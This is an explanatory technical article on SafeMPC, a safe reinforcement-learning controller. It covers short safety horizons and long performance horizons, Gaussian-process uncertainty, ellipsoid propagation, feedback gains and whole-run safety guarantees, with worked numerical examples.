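# Short Safety Horizons and Long Performance Horizons in Safe Reinforcement Learning

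## What are the safety horizon and the performance horizon?

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error and must obey safety rules throughout, even early on when it still does the task badly. Before each action, many of these agents use a model of the system they control to predict what will happen over the next several time steps. The number of steps predicted is the planning horizon, and one agent can have two. The *safety horizon*, written T, is the number of future steps over which the agent checks that every state it considers possible obeys the safety rules. The *performance horizon*, written H, is the number of future steps over which it estimates reward or cost, which measure how well the task will go.

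*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) proposed SafeMPC, a controller that plans over both horizons at once. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extended it from exploring an unfamiliar system to completing a task with a long-term cost.

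### The system, its constraints and its cost

Control engineers describe a car, a robot arm or a chemical reactor by its *state* x, a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. The controller acts through an *input* u, which for a car means steering, throttle and brake. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. In SafeMPC this rule has two parts:

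x₊ = h(x, u) + g(x, u)

Here x₊ is the state one time step later. The function h is the part that engineers can write down beforehand, usually from physics, and g is the error in h. The agent has h from the start and must estimate g from what it observes. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm, whose standard equations leave out contact with the surroundings and may contain wrong values for the moments of inertia and the centres of mass. In the pendulum simulation that Koller and colleagues used as a first test, h ignored friction and underestimated the pendulum's mass, so g had to correct for both.

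SafeMPC treats g as a fixed function, so the same state and input always lead to the same next state. The agent is unsure of g only because it has too little data, which is called *epistemic uncertainty*. More data can reduce this uncertainty, but it cannot reduce noise such as random gusts of wind at each step. The method also needs g to be reasonably smooth. If g could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states, the agent could not use data from corners the car has already taken to predict what would happen in a new one.

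The safety rules take the form of constraints. A *state constraint* defines the region the state must stay in, such as a highway lane or a race track. An *input constraint* reflects the machinery's physical limits, such as those on a car's acceleration and steering angle. Methods differ in how strictly they enforce these constraints. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish hard constraints, which the system must never break, from probabilistic constraints, which it must satisfy with a stated probability, and soft constraints, which only add a penalty when broken.

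SafeMPC guarantees that the probability of the system *ever* breaking a constraint, over its entire operating life, does not exceed a small number that the designer chooses. This is much stronger than limiting the chance of a violation at each step separately, as many other methods do. A car with an independent 1% chance of leaving the road at each step would almost certainly leave it at least once in a thousand steps. Koller and colleagues also object to methods that only keep the *expected* total of violations below a threshold, because an acceptable average still allows frequent or very large violations.

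Obeying the constraints does not get the task done. For that the agent receives a cost c(x, u) at every step, for example the squared distance between a cart and its target. (Much of the reinforcement learning literature speaks of reward, which is the same idea with the sign reversed.) A *policy* is a rule that picks an input for each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the smallest cumulative discounted cost:

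V = c(x₀, u₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂) + …

The discount factor γ is at least zero and less than one. It keeps the endless sum finite and gives later costs less weight. A larger γ makes the distant future matter more. A cost ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value when γ = 0.9 and about 90% when γ = 0.99.

The cost sum has infinitely many terms, and the constraints apply at every future step, but a computer can predict only finitely many steps. Cutting off the cost sum after H terms makes the estimate less accurate, and the agent may choose a worse action. Cutting off the safety check after T steps could miss a crash at the next step, which would be as bad as any other crash. A finite safety plan must therefore end in a way that ensures the agent can satisfy the constraints at every later step.

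### Planning with a learned model

SafeMPC builds on *model predictive control* (MPC), a planning method in which the controller plans a finite sequence of inputs, applies the first, and plans again from the new state. Replanning at every step lets the controller correct for small prediction errors before they add up.

MPC and reinforcement learning address much the same problem in different ways. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes MPC as solving an optimisation problem during operation with an internal model, and as suited to cases where data are scarce. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy through repeated interaction and does well where data are plentiful, but it struggles with safety. MPC can guarantee that the system satisfies its constraints, but only relative to a particular model. If the model is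 wrong about how a car grips the road, a plan that keeps the car on the track in the model may take it off the track in reality. A controller that learns its model therefore needs some measure of how wrong the model might be.

SafeMPC gets this measure from a *Gaussian process* (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every input. For each observed transition, the designer subtracts the next state that h predicted from the one the system actually reached, which gives the GP a noisy sample of g. A function called the *kernel* sets how similar the values of g at two inputs should be, usually more similar the closer the inputs are. Near the data, the mean follows the observations and the standard deviation is small. The standard deviation grows farther from the data, where the observations constrain the prediction much less.

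Textbook plots of a GP show this uncertainty as a shaded band around the mean that widens where there are no data points. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* draws the band two standard deviations either side of the mean and gives it a 95% probability of containing the true value. For a car that has only driven slowly, the band would be narrow at low speeds and wide at the high speeds a racing driver would like to know more about.

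The *confidence scaling* β is the number of standard deviations within which the true function is assumed to lie. A larger β makes the band more likely to contain g, but it also means treating more states as possible. In theory, β can be chosen so that the band contains g everywhere at once with high probability. This choice depends on a bound on the complexity of g, the measurement noise, and how much information the data can carry about g. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that such quantities are usually unknown and that in practice people choose β by rule of thumb, often with good results.

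In the SafeMPC experiments of 2018 and 2019, Koller and colleagues fixed β at 2 because they judged that the theoretical value can be too cautious. This weakens the link between the proof and the simulations, because a 95% band applies to one input at a time, whereas the proof requires the band to hold jointly for all the predictions the controller relies on during its operating life. A simulation without crashes at β = 2 is good evidence that the controller works on that system, but it does not show that β = 2 satisfies the theorem's condition.

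### The safe set and the backup controller

A finite safety plan relies on two further ingredients, a safe set and a backup controller, to keep the system safe after the plan's last step. Suppose a simple steering controller can always hold a car in the middle of its lane, provided that the car is already near the middle and moving slowly. The states that meet this condition make up the *safe set*, a region from which a known controller can keep the system within its constraints forever. The steering controller is the *backup controller*. If a plan keeps the car in its lane for T steps and ends in the safe set, nobody needs to predict step T + 1, because the backup controller can take over there and keep the car in its lane indefinitely.

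Koller and colleagues at first required the backup controller to keep the system in the safe set once it got there. In 2019 they relaxed this requirement so that the car may drift out of the small central region as long as it stays in the lane, which makes a suitable region somewhat easier to supply.

The agent can also start learning in the safe set, because it can run the backup controller there and record what happens even if h is badly wrong. In the pendulum simulation, it started with 25 such samples. But an agent that never leaves the safe set learns little about the rest of the world, and its performance is limited. A race car, for example, would have to drive slowly along the middle of the track. SafeMPC lets the agent leave the safe set only if it always has a plan for returning that works for every state it considers possible along the way.

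All of this assumes that someone can provide a safe set and a backup controller, which Koller and colleagues concede are difficult to find for general systems. Their experiments do not really test this part of the method, because in the 2019 simulations they derived the backup controller from a simplified version of the *true* dynamics, which an engineer working with an unknown machine would not have. The assumption looks mild for a car in a lane, but much less so for an aircraft or a walking robot, which may have no obvious way of standing still.

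### Why one horizon is not enough

T is the length of the *safety trajectory*. At each step, the controller computes a set containing every state the system could be in, given the uncertainty about g. Every set must lie within the state constraints, and the final set must also lie inside the safe set. The planned inputs must respect the input constraints.

H is the length of the *performance trajectory*, which the controller uses to estimate long-term cost. The controller can compute this trajectory with an approximate model, and Koller and colleagues make no assumptions about the model's quality. If the model is poor, the car will be slow, but the safety guarantee still holds because it depends on the separate safety plan. The safety prediction should err on the side of including too many states. For performance, an estimate of the probable course of events is more useful, because including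 too many states would distort the picture of what is likely to happen.

The other reason for using two horizons is that safety and performance have to be judged over different lengths of time. Koller and colleagues give the example of a race car on a track. An emergency braking plan can be short because it only has to slow the car to a modest speed. Judging a steering move before a bend requires looking further ahead, because the move's value depends on the car's speed after the bend.

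As a hypothetical example of the conflict, suppose the car approaches the bend at 40 metres per second, it can brake at 10 metres per second squared, and the controller works in steps of a tenth of a second. Braking to 20 metres per second takes two seconds, or 20 steps. The effect of the steering move on the speed down the next straight might take eight seconds, or 80 steps, to show.

With a single horizon of 20 steps, this controller can check its braking plans, but its prediction ends before the straight, so a line that is quick into the bend and slow out of it may look best. With a single horizon of 80 steps, the prediction includes the straight, but the safety check must also cover all 80 steps. The set of possible states usually grows with each predicted step, and it may be wider than the track long before the eightieth. The controller then rejects safe actions only because its predicted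 set is larger than the true one (control engineers call this *conservatism*). In the worst case, it finds no acceptable plan and has to fall back on the last safe plan it found, and then on the backup controller.

Using separate horizons avoids this choice. The controller can plan 20 steps ahead for safety and 80 for performance, as long as both plans begin with the same action, the one the car is about to take.

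How far apart T and H should be depends on the system. Koller and colleagues say that a safety manoeuvre typically needs the shorter time scale, but that some tasks may benefit from much longer safety trajectories than the ones they tried. T can't be too short, since the plan has to reach the safe set before it ends. At T = 1 the agent must always stay within one step of the safe set, but the same race car would need 40 steps to brake from 60 metres per second to 20. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the safety trajectory had between one and four steps and the performance trajectory had fifteen.

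## How does the set of possible states grow with each predicted step?

A system's *reachable set* is the exact set of states it could be in after a given number of steps. SafeMPC cannot compute this set because it depends on the unknown function g. Even if g were known, the set could be very complicated, because curved functions can distort simple regions. The controller instead computes a simpler region that contains the reachable set as long as the GP's confidence band contains g. This region usually includes states the system could never reach, and the next prediction has to start from those states too.

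Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids for these regions. An ellipsoid is an ellipse extended to any number of dimensions:

E(p, Q) = the set of states x with (x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1

Here p is the centre of the ellipsoid, and the *shape matrix* Q sets its size and orientation. In one dimension, Q is a single number and the ellipsoid is the interval from p − √Q to p + √Q. In more dimensions, the half-lengths of the axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Q (Messerer, 2021, *Some useful facts about ellipsoids and their application to robust optimal control*). For example, an ellipse with Q = diag(0.04, 0.01) reaches 0.2 from its centre along one axis and 0.1 along the other.

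Ellipsoids are convenient because describing one takes the same number of values after fifty predicted steps as after one. A cart balancing a pole has four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), so its ellipsoid takes four numbers for the centre and ten for the shape.

The set is a single point at the start of a plan because the method assumes the current state is known exactly. If the sensors are noisy, the plan can start from a small ellipsoid around the measurement instead.

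### Moving the ellipsoid through the model

To predict one step ahead, the controller replaces the known function h with its tangent at the centre of the current ellipsoid. For a fixed input u this gives

x₊ ≈ h(p, u) + A(x − p) + μ(p, u)

where A is the matrix of slopes of h with respect to the state, and μ(p, u) is the GP's mean estimate of g at the centre. For the moment, the controller uses that one value of μ for every state in the ellipsoid.

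The right-hand side is an *affine* function of x (a linear function plus a constant), so it maps ellipsoids to ellipsoids. Any state in E(p, Q) has the form p + Q^½w, where w is a vector of length at most one. The function maps this state to h(p, u) + μ(p, u) + AQ^½w. These new states fill an ellipsoid with centre h(p, u) + μ(p, u) and shape matrix (AQ^½)(AQ^½)ᵀ = AQAᵀ.

This step adds no slack, because the new ellipsoid is the exact image of the old one under the affine function, but it can still make the set much larger. With a slope of 1.1 in one dimension, two states that start 0.10 apart end up 0.11 apart. A pendulum balanced upright behaves like this, because the further it tilts, the faster it falls. In a system with slopes below one, such as a weight on a heavily damped spring, neighbouring states move closer together and the set shrinks.

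### Bounding the error of the tangent model

The true next state differs from this prediction because the GP may be wrong at the centre, g may differ elsewhere in the ellipsoid, and h is curved. SafeMPC bounds the total error in each state variable by

d = βσ + L_g·l + (L_∇h/2)·l²

where l is the largest distance from the centre to any state in the ellipsoid.

The term βσ covers the GP's error at the centre of the ellipsoid, where σ is the standard deviation at that point. It does not depend on the ellipsoid's size. On the first step, the set is a single point and l = 0, so d equals βσ. New data reduce βσ more directly than any other term, provided the data come from near the planned centre.

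The term L_g·l is needed because the controller used the GP's estimate at the centre for the whole ellipsoid. L_g is the *Lipschitz constant* of g, the greatest amount by which g can change per unit of distance. At a state a distance l from the centre, g can therefore differ from its central value by at most L_g·l. The GP's band only has to hold at the centres of the ellipsoids, since this term accounts for the other states.

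The last term covers the curvature of h. L_∇h limits how quickly the slope of h can change, so by Taylor's theorem the gap between the curve and its tangent is at most half of L_∇h times the squared distance. With L_∇h = 0.2, the gap is at most 0.001 at a distance of 0.1 but can reach 0.1 at a distance of 1, so the curvature matters much more for a large set than for a small one.

The value of l should be the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Q, not the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹ as printed in both SafeMPC papers. For an interval with Q = 0.04, the distance from the centre to either end is 0.2, while Q⁻¹ is 25. The printed value would also fall as the set grew, when it should rise. This looks like a writing error, because the more general formula that both papers give a little earlier includes the square root.

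Much of the slack comes from d. The controller applies the largest distance l to every state in the ellipsoid, even those near the centre. It also uses constants that hold over the whole operating region, so if the dynamics curve sharply in one part of that region, the error bound rises everywhere. A long, thin ellipsoid makes this worse, because l measures its longest axis and the resulting error widens the set in every direction. For a pendulum, a wide range of possible speeds would add to the uncertainty about the angle. The size of this effect depends on the units, since l combines radians with radians per second.

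Lew and Pavone (2020) argue in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* that methods that bound a Taylor remainder with Lipschitz constants often produce sets too large to be useful, even when the constants are known. They add that precise constants are rarely available when the model comes from data.

### Enclosing the error in an ellipsoid

The bound d has one entry for each state variable, so the possible errors fill a box that extends from −d to +d along each axis. The controller needs an ellipsoid, and one that encloses the box must reach its corners. For a box with half-widths b₁, …, bₙ, the shape matrix

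n · diag(b₁², …, bₙ²)

is large enough. At a corner, each of the n variables contributes bⱼ²/(n·bⱼ²) = 1/n to the ellipsoid's formula, and the contributions add up to exactly one.

Koller and colleagues also misprint the shape matrix, giving it as √n · diag(b₁, …, bₙ), without squaring the half-widths. For two variables with half-widths of 1, this ellipse misses the corners of the box, so the set could leave out states that the system can reach. With half-widths of 0.02, the ellipse encloses the box but extends 0.168 along each axis, although 0.028 would be enough. The safety proof only requires the ellipsoid to contain the box, so it holds with the corrected matrix.

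The more state variables there are, the further the ellipsoid has to extend beyond the box to reach its corners. With n variables, it extends √n times as far as the box along each axis, which is 41% further for a pendulum with two variables and twice as far for the cart and pole with four. In four dimensions, its volume is almost five times that of the box.

The box also has to cover the errors in all the variables at once. SafeMPC fits a separate GP to each variable. With β = 2, the GPs' own probabilities imply only about an 83% chance that all four errors in a single cart-and-pole prediction lie within their bands.

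### Adding the two ellipsoids

The controller now has an ellipsoid of predicted states, with shape Q₁ = AQAᵀ, and an ellipsoid of errors, with shape Q₂ = n·diag(d²). Any predicted state could occur together with any error, so the next set must contain every sum of a state from one and an error from the other (mathematicians call this the *Minkowski sum*). The sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, but for any positive number c it fits inside one with shape

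Q₊ = (1 + 1/c)·Q₁ + (1 + c)·Q₂

Each choice of c gives a different ellipsoid. SafeMPC picks the one with the smallest *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries of Q₊, which equals the sum of the squared half-lengths of the axes. That choice is

c = √(Tr Q₁ / Tr Q₂)

In one dimension the formula gives a radius of √Q₁ + √Q₂, so the enclosure equals the true sum. (On the first step Q₁ is zero, and the next set is the ellipsoid of errors.) In more dimensions the enclosure is usually larger than the true sum. Suppose one ellipse has half-lengths of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and the other has half-lengths of 0.1 horizontally and 1 vertically. Their true sum reaches 1.1 from the centre along both axes. The best c is 1, which gives a circle of radius 1.42. This circle touches the true sum along the diagonals and overshoots it by 29% along the axes.

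A controller that needs a tight bound only in the horizontal direction could get a better one. *Ellipsoidal Calculus*, part of the documentation for the Ellipsoidal Toolbox software, gives a formula for an outer ellipsoid that touches the true sum in any one chosen direction. For the horizontal direction in this example, the formula corresponds to c = 10, which makes the horizontal reach exactly 1.1 but raises the vertical reach to 3.3. That trade might be acceptable for a car driving beside a wall, although the extra vertical slack would feed into l and all later steps.

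Choosing c separately at each step may also miss the best sequence of choices for the whole plan. Messerer (2023), in *Optimal ellipsoidal overapproximations for robust optimal control*, shows that for a linear system one can choose all the values of c together by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers can do reliably. Choosing step by step still finds the best sequence in special cases, such as when A is the identity matrix and only the size of the last ellipsoid matters.

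Repeating these operations gives one ellipsoid for each step of the plan. Computing l at each step requires an eigenvalue, which Koller and colleagues approximate using as many iterations as the square of the number of state variables, or 16 for the cart and pole. They found this accurate enough in practice, though the proof assumes the exact value. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) replaces the GP with neural networks but also moves ellipsoids forward with a first-order Taylor approximation and enlarges them to cover the remaining error.

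### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real machine. Take a system with one state variable, where h has slope 1.1, βσ = 0.02, L_g = 0.1 and L_∇h = 0.2. The set is an interval, and its radius r (half its width) is also the largest distance l. One step changes the radius to

r₊ = 1.1r + 0.02 + 0.1r + 0.1r² = 1.2r + 0.1r² + 0.02

If the starting state is known, so that r = 0, the first five radii are 0.020, 0.044, 0.073, 0.108 and 0.151. If the plan has to finish inside a safe set of half-width 0.12, and its last interval is centred in that set, the controller can plan at most four steps.

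Most of the growth comes from multiplying existing uncertainty. In the fifth step, the slope of h turns a radius of 0.108 into 0.119. The GP's error at the centre adds 0.020, the variation of g within the interval adds 0.011, and the curvature of h adds only 0.001. Halving βσ to 0.01 would therefore give the controller only two more steps, not double the number, because the radius would be 0.101 after six steps and 0.132 after seven. The example also keeps σ constant, whereas in a real plan that moved away from the data, σ would be larger at later steps.

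Ignoring the small r² term, the growth follows a simple formula. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use it for a related problem, in which the error comes from replacing an MPC controller with a neural network. If each step multiplies existing errors by at most L and adds a new error of at most w, the radius after k steps is at most

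w · (Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is below one, the radius never exceeds w/(1 − L). At L = 1, where that formula would divide by zero, each step adds w. When L is above one, the radius grows geometrically. After 30 steps it is about 66 times w for L = 1.05 and about 1,180 times w for L = 1.2. The error that Alsmeier and colleagues' stability proof can tolerate then shrinks by a factor of L for every step added to the horizon.

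More state variables make the set grow faster, even if every variable has the same numbers as before. Suppose that A multiplies all distances by 1.1 and the error bound for each variable stays as it was. The sets are then circles or balls, and the only change is the factor √n from enclosing the error box:

r₊ = 1.1r + √n·(0.02 + 0.1r + 0.1r²)

With two variables, the radii are 0.028, 0.064, 0.108 and 0.164, so three steps fit in a safe set with half-width 0.12 in every direction. With four variables, they are 0.040, 0.092 and 0.162, so only two steps fit. The error in each variable follows the same formula throughout, so in this example the horizon shrinks from four steps to two because of the shape chosen for the error set.

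### Why the errors add up in full

The errors of successive steps would partly cancel if the noise at each step were independent, because variances would then add rather than radii. Messerer (2021) points out that for a linear system with Gaussian noise, the shape matrix after one step is exactly AQAᵀ plus the shape matrix of the noise, so the factors 1 + 1/c and 1 + c are unnecessary. With a slope of 1 and a noise level of 0.02 per step, the spread after 16 steps would be 0.08, compared with a worst-case radius of 0.32.

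SafeMPC cannot rely on this cancellation, because its uncertainty is epistemic. If the model underestimates how far a car slides on a wet road at one step, it will probably do so at the next step too, and the errors may all add up in the same direction. A set computed as if the errors were independent could then be too small.

But treating every step as a new worst case makes the set of possible states too large. A fixed g cannot be at the top of its band at one step and at the bottom when the system returns to the same state with the same input. The recursion allows this because it doesn't track which function g produced each state. In an example from Lew and Pavone, a system starts at 1 and multiplies its state at each step by θ, which is fixed at either 1 or 2. After two steps the state must be 1 or 4. A recursion that allows θ to change between steps also includes 2, which no fixed θ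 can produce. Their method avoids this source of overestimation by sampling whole trajectories, each with one value of θ.

### Adding feedback to the plan

So far the plan has been a fixed list of inputs, like a series of steering movements that a driver memorises and then performs with their eyes closed. A small early error grows at every later step because the plan doesn't correct for it. Koller and colleagues warn that sets predicted this way can "quickly grow unreasonably large".

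A real driver would see the car drifting and steer back. SafeMPC puts such corrections into the plan by replacing each fixed input with a rule,

u = k + K(x − p)

where k is the input planned for the centre of the ellipsoid. The *feedback gain* K sets how strongly the controller responds when the state turns out to be away from that centre. If B is the matrix of slopes of h with respect to the input, the predicted ellipsoid now has shape

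(A + BK) Q (A + BK)ᵀ

A well-chosen feedback gain K makes A + BK much smaller than A, so less of the old error carries over to the next step and the possible states stay closer to the centre. Each step still adds a new error of βσ, because feedback does not reduce the uncertainty about g.

In the one-dimensional example, let the input change the next state one for one and take K = −0.6. If the state is 0.1 above the centre, the controller lowers the input by 0.06. This feedback reduces the slope from 1.1 to 0.5.

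The error terms rise slightly, because states away from the centre now also have different inputs, and both g and h depend on the input. The distance l therefore has to include the change in input as well as the change in state. It becomes r√(1 + 0.6²), or about 1.17r, and the recursion becomes

r₊ ≈ 0.617r + 0.136r² + 0.02

| Step | Radius without feedback | Radius with K = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
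| 2 | 0.044 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.151 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.050 |

With feedback, the radius levels off near 0.053, where the new error at each step balances the contraction. The set would then fit inside the safe set of half-width 0.12 after any number of steps. This holds as long as βσ stays below about 0.044. If βσ were above about 0.27, the radius would not level off, because the set would grow wide enough for the r² term to outweigh the contraction. A plan that goes far from the data could have this problem even with good feedback.

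In several dimensions, feedback that eventually brings states together may first push them apart. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) shrinks every vector in the long run, but applying it once more than doubles the length of the vector (0, 1). An ellipsoid measured by its longest axis would grow at that step and accumulate a larger error. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) bounds its reachable sets with *contraction metrics*, which measure distance in a way that makes neighbouring trajectories of the controlled system move closer together.

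### What feedback costs

The corrections use up part of the input range. For the plan to be valid, the input must stay within its limits for every state in the ellipsoid, including the ones that call for the largest correction. In one dimension, with inputs limited to between −u_max and u_max, this requires

|k| + |K|·r ≤ u_max

If a car's safety plan uses full braking, no braking is left to correct an error, so the plan has to brake a little less than the car can. The first input is an exception because the present state is known, so r is zero and k can take any value the machinery allows.

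Stronger feedback does not always need a larger reserve, since it also makes the set smaller. This table continues the example with other gains:

| Gain K | Multiplier of r, ignoring r² | Radius where growth stops | Input range reserved on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | never stops | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.62 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| −1.1 | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| −1.6 | 0.69 | 0.070 | 0.112 |

A gain of −1.1 cancels the slope of h completely, and in the long run it needs less input than a gain of −0.6. A gain of −1.6 overcorrects, so the state lands on the other side of the centre. The set ends up larger than with −0.6, and the reserve more than triples. Complete cancellation is rarely possible on a real machine. The cart and pole, for example, have four state variables but only one motor, so no single push can correct errors in all four.

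SafeMPC fixes the gains K in advance and lets the optimiser choose only k at each step. Koller and colleagues found that optimising K as well appeared difficult, both for numerical stability and for computing time. They do not go into detail, but the difficulty probably comes from the recursion, because the gain at one step changes the size of every later ellipsoid and also appears in l and in the input constraints. For the cart and pole, the optimiser would have to choose four gains at each step in addition to the one input.

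A fixed gain cannot decrease when the plan comes close to an input limit, and one designed for a pendulum near the upright position may work less well once the pendulum has tilted. Even so, Koller and colleagues report that including feedback improved performance significantly. Messerer (2023) leaves open how much optimising K and c together would improve on computing a standard gain beforehand and choosing c step by step. He also notes that c matters less once feedback has made the sets small.

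### Using the slope of the GP's mean

The recursion so far uses the GP's mean only at the centre of each ellipsoid. A GP with enough data also estimates how g changes around that point, but the term L_g·l does not use this estimate. Even if the data show that g falls steadily as the state increases, the controller still allows for g rising at its maximum rate.

In 2018, Koller and colleagues mentioned that replacing the GP's mean with its tangent would make the predictions less conservative, and left out the details for clarity. They worked out this second propagation in 2019. If A_μ is the matrix of slopes of the GP's mean with respect to the state, the predicted ellipsoid for a fixed input has shape

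(A + A_μ) Q (A + A_μ)ᵀ

and the error bound becomes

d = β(σ + L_σ·l) + ((L_∇h + L_∇μ)/2)·l²

The term βL_σ·l replaces L_g·l. The constant L_σ limits how quickly the GP's standard deviation can change with distance. This term is needed because the controller now relies on the GP at states away from the centre, where the band may be wider. The new constant L_∇μ limits how quickly the slope of the mean changes. It accounts for the gap between the mean and its tangent, as L_∇h does for h. The rest of the recursion is unchanged.

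Suppose, in the same illustrative system without feedback, that the GP's mean has a slope of −0.05, β = 2, L_σ = 0.01 and L_∇μ = 0.1. The recursion is then

r₊ = 1.07r + 0.15r² + 0.02

and the radii are 0.020, 0.041, 0.065, 0.090, 0.117 and 0.148. Five steps fit in the safe set instead of four. But if the slope of the mean were +0.08, the radius would be multiplied by 1.2 as before, and the larger r² term would make the set very slightly wider than in the original version. With a slope of −0.05 and L_σ = 0.1, the multiplier would be 1.25. The second propagation therefore helps when the GP has learned the slope of g well and its uncertainty changes slowly, and it can do harm near the edge of the data, where the uncertainty may rise steeply.

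Its other advantage is that it does not need L_g, a property of the function the agent is trying to learn. The constants L_∇h, L_∇μ and L_σ describe functions that the controller can evaluate, and Koller and colleagues suggest finding them with global optimisation. However, the GP's mean and standard deviation change whenever the agent adds data, so their constants would need updating. Koller and colleagues say only that the second version may be less conservative in many applications. Their experiments vary the lengths of the two horizons but do not compare the two versions of the propagation.

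## What does this growth do to a safety guarantee?

A safety guarantee can weaken over a long horizon in two ways. The probability that the whole prediction is right may fall with every step, or it may stay the same while the predicted sets grow so large that few plans pass the safety check. Under the assumptions that Koller and colleagues made in 2018, lengthening the plan causes only the second problem for SafeMPC.

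### Probabilities that fall with every step

If a car has an independent 1% chance of leaving the road at each step, its chance of staying on the road for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A designer who wants a 95% chance of staying safe for the whole run can use a *union bound* (Boole's inequality), which states that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Dividing the 5% risk equally among 100 steps allows each step a failure probability of 0.0005. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, and the shares need not be equal. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) splits a joint constraint this way and requires only that the individual risks add up to no more than the total. A car could then take more of its allowed risk in a narrow bend and less on a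 straight.

Allowing a smaller chance of a miss at each step makes the sets larger. If the prediction error is Gaussian, a band that misses it 5% of the time extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. Splitting that 5% equally among 100 steps leaves 0.05% for each and widens the band to 3.48 standard deviations, and splitting it among 10,000 steps widens it to about 4.56. The band keeps widening slowly as steps are added. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) derives a bound for systems with fresh noise at every step, in which the union bound contributes a term that grows with √(log T), where T is the number of steps. Even this growth can make the sets too conservative for long tasks.

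### One probability for the whole run

SafeMPC instead limits the risk for the whole run to a single number δ:

Pr[at every time step, the state and the input obey their constraints] ≥ 1 − δ

One number can cover a run of any length because g is a fixed function. In 2018, Koller and colleagues assumed that g belongs to a class of smooth functions built from the GP's kernel, called a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). They also assumed a known limit B on its *norm*, which measures how complex the function is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the GP's band then contains g at every state and input, and after any number N of data points, if the confidence scaling is

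β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here λ describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ is the *information capacity*, the most one could learn about g from N data points.

The horizon T does not appear in this formula. The designer accepts the risk δ once, for the band failing to contain g at any point or time. If the band does contain g everywhere and at all times, every set computed from it is correct, however many steps ahead. Similarly, if a sea chart has a 95% chance of showing every rock, sailing further does not raise the chance that the chart is wrong.

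Lowering the accepted risk raises β only slightly. With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and γ = 10 (illustrative values), β is 2.50 for a 5% risk and 2.69 for a 0.1% risk. More data raise β by more, since γ grows with N. At γ = 40, the 5% risk needs β = 3.65. For many common kernels, however, γ grows more slowly than the number of data points, and the standard deviation that β multiplies usually falls as data accumulate.

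In 2019, Koller and colleagues stated their theorem under a weaker assumption. The band only has to contain g at T inputs per time step, one for each step of the plan, but it must still contain g at all of these inputs jointly over the whole operating time. More statistical models can satisfy this assumption, but β may now depend on T, so a longer plan may need a wider band.

The effect can be small. Suppose that g is itself a random draw from the GP, so that its errors are Gaussian. A union bound over the n state variables, the T planned inputs and all time steps gives

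β = √(2 ln(nTπ²N²/(6δ)))

when the agent collects one data point per step. For a pendulum with two state variables, 200 data points and δ = 0.05, β is 5.69 at T = 4 and 5.81 at T = 8. Doubling the plan widens the band by about 2%.

The weaker assumption suits the first version of the propagation, which uses the band only at the centres of the ellipsoids. The second version also needs the band at the true future states, which nobody can list in advance because they depend on g. Koller and colleagues' proof cites the stronger result, which covers all inputs. The weaker assumption has to cover more inputs if the agent updates its model less often. In the cart-and-pole experiments, the agent updated the GP only after each episode of 50 steps, so with T = 4 a single model had to be right at 200 planned inputs.

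### Larger sets leave fewer usable plans

A correct set is useful only if it fits inside the constraints. In SafeMPC, the constraint region has flat sides, each of which requires a·x ≤ b. Here a is a vector of length one that points towards the side, and b fixes the side's position. Every state in an ellipsoid E(p, Q) meets this requirement exactly when

a·p + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

The square root is the distance the ellipsoid extends from its centre towards that side. For the ellipse with Q = diag(0.04, 0.01), the centre must stay at least 0.2 away from a side to its right, 0.1 from a side above it, and 0.144 from a slanted side with a = (0.6, 0.8). As the ellipsoid grows, the centre must stay further from every side.

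The same happens at the safe set. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the safe set had a half-width of 0.12. The last predicted interval fits only if its centre is at least one radius away from both ends, which leaves the following share of the safe set for the centre:

| Steps in the plan | Without feedback | With K = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 63% | 73% |
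| 3 | 39% | 67% |
| 4 | 10% | 63% |
| 5 | none | 60% |

Without feedback, a four-step plan has to aim for a target 0.024 wide in the middle of a safe set 0.24 wide. Few input sequences will do this, and with five steps none will.

The guarantee still holds in the last row. A controller that finds no acceptable plan and always uses its backup satisfies the theorem, although it learns very little. More steps also give the system more time to return, so a longer plan can sometimes certify an action that a shorter one can't. In Koller and colleagues' pendulum tests, this advantage ran out at a short plan length, and they called the exploration at T = 5 "too cautious".

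### How a finite plan protects the system forever

At each time step, SafeMPC looks for T feedback rules that satisfy four conditions:

- The first set is the current state, and each later set follows from the one before it.
- Every set before the last lies within the state constraints.
- The planned inputs stay within their limits for every state in the sets.
- The last set lies inside the safe set.

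The last condition is the *terminal constraint*. In the pendulum simulation, Koller and colleagues imposed no state constraints, so the terminal constraint alone kept the pendulum from falling.

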